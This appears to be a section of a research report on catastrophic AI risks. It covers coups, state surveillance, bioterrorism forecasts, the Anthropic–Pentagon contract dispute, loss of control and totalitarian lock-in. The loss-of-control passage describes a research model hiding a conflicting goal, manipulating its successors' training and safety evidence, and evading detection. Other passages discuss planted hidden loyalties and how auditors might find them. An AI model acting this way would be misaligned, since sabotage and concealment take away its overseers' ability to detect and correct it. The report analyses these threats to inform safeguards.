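OpenAI is right that a law or a labelling standard may do more against ordinary disinformation than a test would. But its usage rules are less reassuring about state control, because they apply to customers and not to a government with its own model. They also wouldn't do much to stop senior people at OpenAI from misusing a model.

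### Where the concern does appear

Anthropic comes closest to addressing coups. Its threshold for automated research mentions the global balance of power and comes with a recommendation to restrain malicious insiders, even those as senior as the chief executive. Anthropic also wants developers to account for internal tools that have fewer restrictions than public products, and for unauthorised changes to models.

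The company also plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders, including training that conflicts with Claude's constitution, the public document that defines how the model should behave. This could catch someone trying to plant a hidden loyalty. But the recommendation about insiders is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it if other companies don't. The chief executive is one of the two people who decide whether the company's risk assessments are adequate, although the board and an independent trust receive them.

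A security policy designed around weapons can fail to address coups. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard it was introducing. It reasoned that the danger from weapons came from large numbers of users getting a model without safeguards, so the few employees able to steal one hardly affected the risk. But one such employee might be enough for a coup.

Other texts focus on manipulation. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a level for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to assess the risk that a model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Some members of the European Parliament complained that a draft of the code had made testing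 for disinformation and harm to democracy optional. Neither text covers a government that uses AI to read messages or automate its police.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain uses outright. Since February 2025 it has prohibited several practices relevant to state control:

- harmful manipulation through deceptive or subliminal techniques
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
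- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality
- building face-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately
- inferring political opinions, religion or race from biometric data
- live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as preventing a terrorist attack

These bans depend on how a system is used, not how capable it is, so even an old, simple program that scored citizens could break the law. But the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government would probably want to put its surveillance in that category. Article 5 also doesn't specifically ban using a language model to read a whole population's messages, although other laws on privacy and fundamental rights would apply.

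The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, asked governments to agree on international limits on AI by the end of 2026. Its examples of possible limits include bans on using AI for mass surveillance and social scoring. The organisers distinguish limits on how people use AI from limits on what AI systems can do, and they put surveillance in the first group.

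### Capability, use or access?

A threshold based only on capability would work badly for surveillance, because models that can read and summarise messages are already widely available. A ban on certain uses would address surveillance more directly, but the government that must enforce it may also be the one breaking it. For coups, access matters most: who can give orders to the strongest systems, who can change them, and whether anyone else would notice. A useful threshold would probably need to combine capability, use and access. The triggers in this sketch are invented.

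| Concern | What to measure | Possible trigger | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance labour | Inhabitants one officer can monitor with AI, at a fixed rate of error | 10,000 (the Stasi had 180 per officer) | Capability |
| Automated force | People who would have to cooperate before armed units carried out an unlawful order | Fewer than 100 | Use |
| Hidden loyalties | Share of deliberately planted loyalties that outside auditors find | Below 95% | Access |
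| Exclusive control | Time between a few insiders getting a model and an independent overseer getting equal access | More than one month | Access |

Testers could measure the first item without spying on anyone. They could invent a town of 10,000 people, write a year of messages for them, hide a few organisers among the residents and record how many of the organisers a single officer finds with a model's help. Like the harmless stand-ins in biology, the invented town would be an imperfect substitute, because real people are less predictable than invented ones. Governments could also use a published test to improve their systems, so testers might have to keep the details private.

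The two access measures are the most practical for an AI company. It controls its own permissions, and it could test whether auditors can find loyalties that another team has planted. Planted loyalties might be easier to find than real ones, so a high score on this test would offer only limited reassurance. Only an army's government, or a legislature with real powers of inspection, could establish how many people the army would need to carry out an unlawful order. A company could ask for that number before selling a system to control weapons, and refuse the sale if the number was too low. The company would not have this influence over a government that trained its own model or downloaded a free one.

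## Does AI already strengthen state control?

Facial recognition has helped Chinese local governments contain protest, according to the best study of the question. Governments also use language models to watch and influence people, but nobody has measured how much control this gives them. No group is known to have used AI to seize a government, so the evidence on coups comes from older cases in which soldiers obeyed or refused orders.

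### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines three sets of records. The first lists 9,267 protests, public demands and threats that the news media reported in China between 2014 and 2020. The second contains almost three million government contracts, including 28,023 between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms. The third covers the software that 7,837 facial-recognition firms registered with the government.

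Local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest. A rise of one standard deviation in a prefecture's unrest was followed by a rise of 0.2 standard deviations in purchases the next quarter. (A prefecture is usually a city and the area around it, and a standard deviation measures how much a quantity typically varies.) Police departments that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a modest example of AI replacing some of the labour that surveillance needs.

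Places with more unrest buy more facial recognition, so a simple comparison could make the technology look useless even if it worked. Beraja and colleagues got around this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest. An algorithm searched 18 weather measurements for the conditions that best predicted unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. The researchers then compared how strongly such weather affected unrest in prefectures with more and less facial recognition.

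Their main estimate is

unrest = 0.918 × W − 0.008 × A − 0.227 × W × A,

where W is how favourable the weather is to unrest and A is how much facial recognition the local security agencies have already bought. All three quantities are in standard deviations from the average, and the formula omits the adjustments for place, date and local income.

| Weather | Unrest with average facial recognition | Unrest with one standard deviation more |
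|---|---|---|
| Less favourable to unrest (W = −1) | −0.92 | −0.70 |
| Average (W = 0) | 0 | −0.01 |
| More favourable to unrest (W = 1) | 0.92 | 0.68 |

The extra facial recognition cut the effect of the weather by a quarter. This result is significant only at the 10% level, but it reaches the usual 5% level when the researchers allow for differences in population. When agencies also bought cameras, the published figures imply that the effect fell by more than half, though cameras alone didn't reduce it.

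The middle row is just as important. In average weather, the extra facial recognition makes almost no difference, so the study is evidence that the technology dampens surges of unrest, not that it lowers the usual amount. (The first row even has more unrest with the technology than without it, but that difference could easily be chance.)

Several checks make a causal effect credible, even though prefectures that buy facial recognition might be better run, or more repressive in other ways. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-security bodies had no such effect, and neither past unrest nor local leaders' chances of promotion explained the result. Allowing for police hiring barely changed it. But these checks can't rule out every other explanation, since a government that bought facial recognition might also have recruited more informers, whom the data don't cover. Unrest is also very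 uneven. The average prefecture had 2.4 events a quarter, with a standard deviation of 18.5, so a few very restless places may have influenced the estimates a lot.

The firms that sold the systems also benefited. Within two years of a first contract with a security agency in an area with unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products (48.6%) than it otherwise would have. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. These firms were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contracts came from other agencies in areas with similar unrest. That is a large increase from a small base, since only 1% of firms with such security contracts exported at all.

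The two findings suggest a loop. Unrest leads to purchases, which give firms money and police data to improve their products, and better products help to contain unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

### How far the result reaches

The study covers one technology in one country, and its data end in 2020. China already had a large police force, dense camera networks and photographs of its citizens on file. A government without these might gain much less from the same software.

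Other governments have used facial recognition against dissent. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises a press report that Uganda used technology from the Chinese company Huawei to crack down on dissent after anti-government protests. In Moscow, the metro's cameras identified Nikolay Glukhin, who had staged a one-man demonstration in 2019. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, report that he took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2023 that mass facial recognition without strict legal safeguards violates privacy. His case shows that such a system can catch a protester, but not how many other people stayed at home for fear of being caught.

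The Chinese result also may not apply to language models. Facial recognition identifies people, often by matching a photograph the police already have. A language model that reads messages has to infer what someone thinks or plans, which is harder to do and to check.

### What governments do with language models

Some of the evidence on censorship comes from a leak. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described an unsecured Chinese database of 133,000 texts for a language model to sort by political sensitivity, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. The leak didn't show who had built the system or whether it worked.

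The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that receives money from Australia's defence department, reported in December 2025 that China was developing models in minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan to monitor public opinion. Two months earlier, OpenAI had described a user who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. The request suggests that someone wanted to build the system, but doesn't show that anyone did.

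OpenAI's threat reports, which describe accounts the company has banned, offer the most detail on propaganda. According to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), the company disrupted ten malicious operations in three months, four of them probably Chinese. One Chinese operation used ChatGPT to write internal documents, and another used it to write marketing material for its own services.

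In a case from February 2026, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), the model refused, but the user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations against critics at home and abroad. Taiwan News reports that these operations involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on dozens of platforms.

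An operation like this would need far fewer staff if AI had already replaced human labour in propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) likewise finds that groups running such operations typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. They may also use different companies' models for different steps, so a refusal from one model may only inconvenience them.

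OpenAI can see only how people use its own products. A security ministry that runs a free model on its own computers won't appear in these reports, and the users who do appear may be the careless ones. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in some of what it reports. The *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert Chinese campaign against building data centres in the United States, which OpenAI needs. The campaign may well have been real, but independent researchers would be better placed to judge how much it mattered.

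| Technology and place | Documented use | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition, China | Security agencies bought it after unrest | Unrest reacted less to favourable weather |
| Facial recognition, Uganda | The government used it against protesters | None measured |
| Facial recognition, Moscow | Metro cameras identified a lone demonstrator | One person caught; effect on protest unknown |
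| Language model, Chinese censorship | Someone prepared 133,000 examples for it | None measured |
| ChatGPT, Chinese covert operations | A user edited reports with it | None measured |

Where the last column shows no result, the effect could still be large. Researchers could study facial recognition because China published its contracts and protests happen in public, but they have no comparable record of messages that censors deleted or opinions that people chose not to express.

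### Can AI mislead the rulers who use it?

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI could make dictators worse at governing. Democratic leaders learn of their mistakes from elections, newspapers and open criticism. Dictators suppress all three, so they often don't know what their people think. Machine learning appears to solve this problem, because dictators can use it to estimate public opinion from people's behaviour without giving them a vote.

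But the estimates reproduce distortions in the data, because people who fear the police hide their views and officials hide bad news. Suppose two towns each have 100 opponents of the government, but the police once recorded 60 in the first town and 40 in the second. A model trained on those records sends 60% of the officers to the first town. If the number of opponents found in each town is proportional to the number of officers there, the new records show the same 60–40 split, and the model appears to have been right. In a democracy, a journalist or an opposition party might expose the error. Farrell and colleagues think that in an autocracy much of the bias would remain invisible, especially to the people at the top.

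Anastasopoulos and Lian add that every system for predicting dissent needs a threshold for suspicion. A low threshold leads the police to harass many innocent people, who may then become opponents, while a high one lets real opponents escape. They argue that better technology can't remove this dilemma, because opponents are rare, people change their behaviour to avoid detection, and officials manipulate the figures their superiors use to judge them.

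Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that the trade-off never disappears, but its size matters. In the previous section's example, cutting the rate of false alarms from 1% to 0.01% raised the share of the list that was correct from almost none to nearly half. The police could also use AI to track people they already suspect, which is easier, and Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI does this well.

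Their main example is China's pandemic health code, an app that gave each person a green, yellow or red status. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. Arbitrary restrictions like this contributed to the nationwide protests that November, when people held up blank sheets of paper so that censors would have no words to ban. The government dropped most of its pandemic rules within weeks, but it also detained some protesters.

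This is good evidence that digital control can provoke resistance, but weaker evidence about AI's errors, because the officials in Henan misused the code deliberately. It also shows a limit of *AI-tocracy*, which compares prefectures within the same quarter and so can't detect whether AI helps against anger that reaches the whole country at once. Facial recognition might contain many local protests and still leave the government unprepared for a national one.

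AI surveillance also failed to prevent protest in Iran. The government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the rules on covering their hair, but many kept breaking them. In January 2026, millions of people protested in all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

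Citizens can use AI too. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) describes activists who built facial-recognition tools to identify police officers who hid their names at protests. Protesters elsewhere have used masks, umbrellas and laser pointers to defeat cameras. But identifying an officer is useful mainly where a court or newspaper will act on the information. A dictatorship controls the courts and newspapers, as well as the police databases and the phone network, so the same software gives it more power than it gives its opponents.

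Surveillance may also help the government because people censor themselves when they believe the system sees everything. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this a bluff that stops working when people see the system fail. But it might work for years, and a crude system that frightens most people could be enough for a government that doesn't need to identify its opponents precisely.

*Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes a trade-off for autocracies building AI, in which censorship harms research but surveillance produces data that the government can share with domestic firms. The extra commercial software in *AI-tocracy* suggests that the benefits of surveillance data outweighed the harm from censorship in facial recognition. That may not hold for language models, because censorship removes opinions that a model would have to learn to recognise, whereas it leaves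 faces in photographs.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Democracies can also use AI to watch their own citizens, and some of the companies that supply it have tried to set limits. In early 2026, Anthropic was negotiating a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, Anthropic wanted to rule out the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose and refused to let a private supplier decide what it could do with a tool it had acquired.

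The Pentagon reasonably argued that elected governments should make such decisions, but "lawful" is a weak limit on surveillance. American agencies have bought location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant, and much of the relevant law dates from when nobody could have read everything the government could collect.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. He relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

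| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August | Upheld 2–1, 25 September |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism | Anthropic could build restrictions into Claude that interfere with the military's work |
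| Position after the rulings | Blocked | In force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found no real security threat behind the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a supply risk. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she noted Hegseth had proposed, days earlier, using emergency powers to make Anthropic supply its technology. That proposal is hard to reconcile with treating the company as a potential saboteur.

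A federal court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk whether or not the company has bad intentions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority considered the question to be "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its military model after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates.

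This reasoning could create a problem for a proposed safeguard against coups, which is to train models to refuse unlawful orders. The ruling concerns work that the Pentagon considers authorised by its contract, and helping with a coup wouldn't qualify. But a buyer can't know in advance which orders a model will refuse, and the court accepted fear of unwanted refusals as a reason to exclude a supplier. Companies that want military contracts therefore have a reason to build in fewer limits.

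On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, it argued that the majority had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor. In the latest reported step, on 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Unless the court sides with Anthropic, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Other federal agencies may still use it.

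The two sides no longer describe the dispute the same way. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained that Anthropic forbids using its software to manage battles and develop weapons, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those uses are much broader than the two in the original negotiations. Anthropic's limits also hadn't kept Claude out of war. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported in March that the military was still using it in the bombing campaign against Iran.

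Neither ruling settles whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was about what the Pentagon might do, so it isn't evidence that the government has used Claude to watch Americans. But it does illustrate how little a supplier's contract can guarantee, because the government can look for another company that accepts its terms.

### When soldiers and officials refuse

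One of the main obstacles plotters and dictators have faced is that soldiers and officials can refuse to take part. If armed forces depended less on people, that obstacle would disappear. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 230 failed. Their count doesn't include the reasons for failure, so it doesn't show how many attempts failed because soldiers or officials refused.

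Individual cases suggest that refusals can be decisive. In April 1961, French generals seized Algiers to stop Algeria's independence, but many of their conscripts heard President de Gaulle on the radio ordering them not to obey, and the revolt collapsed within days. In Moscow in 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but the assembly still voted against him within hours. South Korea's Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

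Crackdowns on protest depend on obedience in the same way. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns against governments or occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed if members of the security forces changed sides. Success probably also causes some of these defections, because soldiers are more willing to abandon a government that is already losing.

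Governments were looking for more obedient forces long before AI could provide them. One officer's refusal is often not enough to stop a crackdown. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government replaced him, sent his army in under other officers and crushed the protests. Iran's use of foreign militias in 2026 fits the same pattern, since foreigners have fewer ties to the people they are told to shoot.

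If refusals caused a quarter of the 230 failed coups, and AI had removed all of those refusals, the success rate would have risen from 50% to about 62%. If refusals caused half, it would have risen to about 75%. Plotters might also have attempted more coups if they had expected to succeed more often.

However, most coups begin with soldiers who disobey their government. Automated forces that reliably followed lawful orders might have prevented many of the 227 successful coups, including some against elected leaders.

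## How could each capability lead to a global catastrophe?

Each of the three capabilities could lead to a different kind of catastrophe, but only if other conditions also hold. AI that helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction could lead to mass death and, in the extreme case, extinction. AI that improves itself could leave people unable to control it, or give one company or country a decisive lead. State control could lead to lock-in, a political order that is very hard to reverse for a very long time.

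### From weapons help to a pandemic

A model that can teach a novice to make a virus could cause a global catastrophe only if someone wanted to use it that way, obtained the materials, succeeded in the laboratory and released a virus that spread faster than health services could contain it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) therefore recommends analysing the whole chain, including materials, skills and facilities, rather than only models' biological knowledge.

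Righetti (2025) quantifies most of that chain in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. He considers only individuals or very small groups that engineer a virus to start an epidemic, which excludes state programmes and diseases such as anthrax. In the "With AI" column, he assumes that AI systems enable an additional 10% of science graduates to make influenza viruses, that experts judge AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory, and that nobody has added further safeguards.

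| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Science graduates who could make the virus in a laboratory | 1% | 11% |
| People worldwide able to engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Science graduates who would try in a given year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Annual chance of such an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% |
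| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

(Righetti simulated a range of values for each step, so his central estimates don't multiply exactly.)

Righetti estimates that with AI, 11 times as many people could engineer a virus, but an epidemic would be only seven times as likely. The increase in risk is smaller because most of the newly capable people have no doctorate in laboratory biology, and Righetti assumes that such people are much less likely to try. Four in five attacks would still fail to start an epidemic.

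The result depends heavily on motive, which nobody can measure well. If people were ten times less likely to try than Righetti assumes, the annual chance with AI would be about 0.1%, lower than his estimate without it. His 90% range runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower estimates, with an annual chance of 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. If AI also helped attackers find new viruses, Righetti's estimate of expected deaths would rise to 50,000 a year.

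An epidemic that killed 10 million people, the top of Righetti's range, would count as a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's standard, but they left open whether one that killed 2.5 million would.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has tested expert opinion on this risk most directly. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how the estimates would change if AI had certain abilities or if governments and companies took certain precautions. Righetti worked on both studies, so their similar results are not independent.

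| Assumption | Annual risk, median expert |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on sales of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

A risk of 0.3% a year amounts to about 3% over a decade, and 1.5% a year to about 14%. The safeguards would remove roughly nine tenths of the increase, but they are demanding. Governments would require the strongest models to be proprietary, developers would protect them against prompts that get round refusals, and major economies would make DNA suppliers screen their customers and orders. The first two safeguards would fail if anyone could download and modify even one capable model.

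Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Even so, a later survey suggests that the risk is not now 1.5%.

Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* after August 2025, when o3's result was already public. The respondents' median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question was broader and included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two panels differed, so nobody can be sure why the estimate hadn't risen. Participants in the first study may have treated success on the test as a sign that AI was improving faster than they had thought in every way, as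 well as a cause of danger.

The same researchers asked people to predict the results of the laboratory trial in which novices with AI did no better than those without it. The median forecast was that 27% of the group with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. After learning this, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median risk estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

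The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold improvement in laboratory success only about doubled the estimated risk, as one would expect if motive, materials and spread also limit attacks. But the estimates varied widely. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more.

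Extinction would require much more than an epidemic on this scale. A pathogen would have to reach isolated communities and kill almost everyone it infected, or leave too few survivors for humanity to recover. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports on an earlier tournament by the same institute, which asked about events before 2100. The median superforecaster gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity, and the median biorisk expert gave 3%. For extinction, the figures were 0.01% and 1%. The superforecasters considered extinction 80 times less likely than the smaller catastrophe and the experts only three times less likely, so the two groups disagreed most about whether humanity would survive such a catastrophe.

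### From automated research to loss of control

Fast AI progress becomes dangerous if models improve faster than people can test, understand and correct them. METR's review at Anthropic took eleven weeks. If a company progressing at OpenAI's fivefold rate kept working during a review that long, by the end it would be almost three generations of models ahead of the one reviewed. It could wait for each review, but that would slow its progress, and a rival that didn't wait might overtake it.

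People could then lose control of systems that act against human interests. Anthropic expects the opportunity for this to arise first inside major AI companies, where a model that does much of the research could manipulate the training of its successors and the evidence people use to judge their safety. The damage might come much later. Anthropic's policy describes sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe".

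For that to happen, a model would need a goal that conflicts with its developers' aims, either by accident during training or because someone planted it. The model would also have to hide that goal, have enough access to act on it, and go undetected until people could no longer undo the damage. Developers can make any of these conditions less likely, for example by restricting what a model can change or by keeping older systems to check newer ones.

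Automated researchers could also work on safety, and people might not fall behind if oversight improved as fast as the systems' abilities. But Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, and the safety of a model that may be deceiving its testers is hard to check. Anthropic warns that by then AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a company's risk assessments, so people would need to consider whether the systems had tampered with it.

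A decisive lead could be dangerous even if AI systems obeyed their owners perfectly. But the leading company or government would have to turn better software into military or economic power before its rivals caught up, stole the model or attacked its data centres. In a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan discussed Bostrom's 2006 suggestion that a breakthrough in a technology such as AI might let one nation or bloc subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan found this highly implausible, because modern communications would prevent anyone from keeping a monopoly on the breakthrough for long enough.

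His reply is weaker if progress keeps accelerating, because a rival that steals last month's model may still be far behind. If the feedback loop fades, the gap to a rival following the same path six months later keeps shrinking, which makes his reply stronger.

Forecasts of such outcomes are much vaguer than the pandemic forecasts. In the tournament that asked about engineered pathogens, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median answer was 5% for AI causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A separate group was asked only about cases where this happened because people couldn't control the AI, and gave a median of 10%. A narrower outcome can't be more likely than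 the broader one that includes it, so the wording probably influenced the answers.

No forecast comparable to the pandemic study seems to exist for self-improvement. Such a forecast would have to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe in a given year, how much that likelihood would change if AI doubled a company's rate of progress, and by how much stronger oversight would reduce the risk.

### Why a regime might never fall

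A government that used AI to control its population would still have to survive revolts, pressure from other countries and the deaths of its leaders. Caplan's chapter, "The Totalitarian Threat", examines whether past totalitarian regimes fell because such regimes can't last or because they made mistakes that later dictators could avoid. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. The Soviet Union and China moderated after Stalin and Mao died because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth for their predecessors' policies.

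Caplan argues that contact with freer countries weakens a totalitarian regime. Senior officials see that people elsewhere are richer and happier, and some stop believing in the system before their turn comes to lead it. A regime can prevent this by cutting itself off, but its economy and technology then fall behind, and eventually its neighbours can overthrow it. A totalitarian world government wouldn't face this dilemma because it would have no neighbours. A world divided among a few totalitarian states might be almost as stable, since each would only have to keep up with other stagnant societies.

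Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make a regime last longer. Jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep a country in fear, and a camera couldn't identify party members who secretly doubted the ideology. He worries more about technologies that could identify them, such as brain scans, and about longer lives for dictators. But he was writing before language models. An AI system that read an official's messages for twenty years might notice doubts that a camera would miss, although officials would learn to hide their doubts in messages too.

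AI might also remove the need for a human successor. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) describes an institution run by AI systems that preserve a fixed set of goals. The institution would store many copies of the goals, compare them regularly and repair any that had changed. It could also store whole digital minds and consult them when the meaning of a goal was unclear. According to the paper, such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

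Storing the goals might be the easy part. Suppose, for example, that each copy independently has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted each year, and that the institution restores every copy to the majority version at the end of the year.

| Number of copies | Average time until most are corrupted in one year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years |
| 3 | About 3,400 years |
| 11 | About 2.3 billion years |

The calculation fails if one cause can corrupt every copy at once, such as a flaw in the original goals, a hidden instruction from a programmer or a successful cyberattack. Perfect copies also don't guarantee that a regime will apply its goals consistently. A stored mind from 2050 might not understand the world of 3050, and if the institution let it learn, its values might drift. The argument also assumes that developers can make AI systems faithfully pursue a chosen goal, and people fear that developers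 won't solve that problem in time.

Even a very low risk of collapse adds up over such long periods. A regime could have no more than a 0.7% chance of falling in each decade if it were to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years. For a million years, the limit would be 0.0007%. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours notes in *Stable totalitarianism* that no oppressive regime has stayed entrenched and unchanged for much more than a century. It expects the rest of the world to resist strongly, and guesses that a dictator who had the necessary technology and tried to lock in their rule would have a 5% chance of success.

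But a regime can be an existential catastrophe even if it doesn't last forever. Ord calls a world that a government keeps in misery by force an "enforced dystopia". In a passage that 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes, he explains that such a regime is an existential catastrophe if it destroys almost all of humanity's potential, for example by leaving people much more likely to collapse than to recover. If they could still build a good future after its fall, it would be a dark age, however long it had lasted. Ord also points out that technologies such as encrypted messages help people resist, so more powerful technology won't necessarily favour the regime.

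Estimates of the chance of lock-in are individual guesses. Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000 (Econlib, 2008). In his chapter, he lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease, and raised it to 25% if only one remains. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at below 1% over roughly the next century.

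These two estimates are closer than they look, because Caplan's 5% risk over a thousand years would be about 0.5% a century if spread evenly. 80,000 Hours earlier judged the risk to be much lower than Caplan did, but it mistakenly described his 5% as a forecast of perpetual totalitarianism. Neither estimate depends on a measured AI capability, and no panel has forecast how much a particular surveillance system or drone army would change the risk.

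### How one danger can bring on another

Automated research could make the other two dangers arrive sooner. If a model that could replace a leading weapons specialist were three years away at the normal pace of progress, it would arrive in 18 months at double the pace and in about seven months at five times the pace. AI might also design vaccines sooner, but factories, clinical trials and laws on DNA screening would not necessarily keep up. Courts and parliaments would also have less time to set limits on automated policing.

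Caplan argues that foreign competition weakens totalitarian states. A lead in AI research could also remove that competition. A government with much better AI than anyone else could repress its people without falling behind other countries, and might be able to stop those countries from helping them.

Fear of weapons could lead people to accept surveillance that they would otherwise reject. Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that would by default destroy the civilisation that discovers it. His example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from common materials. If one in a million people wanted to use such a bomb, a world of 8 billion would have 8,000 potential attackers. For a 90% chance of stopping them all, the police could have no more than about a 1 in 76,000 chance of missing each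 one.

Bostrom concludes that such a world could protect itself only with extremely effective policing and global governance. He sketches a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and computers and officials watch for suspicious activity. A government could easily use the same system to find dissidents.

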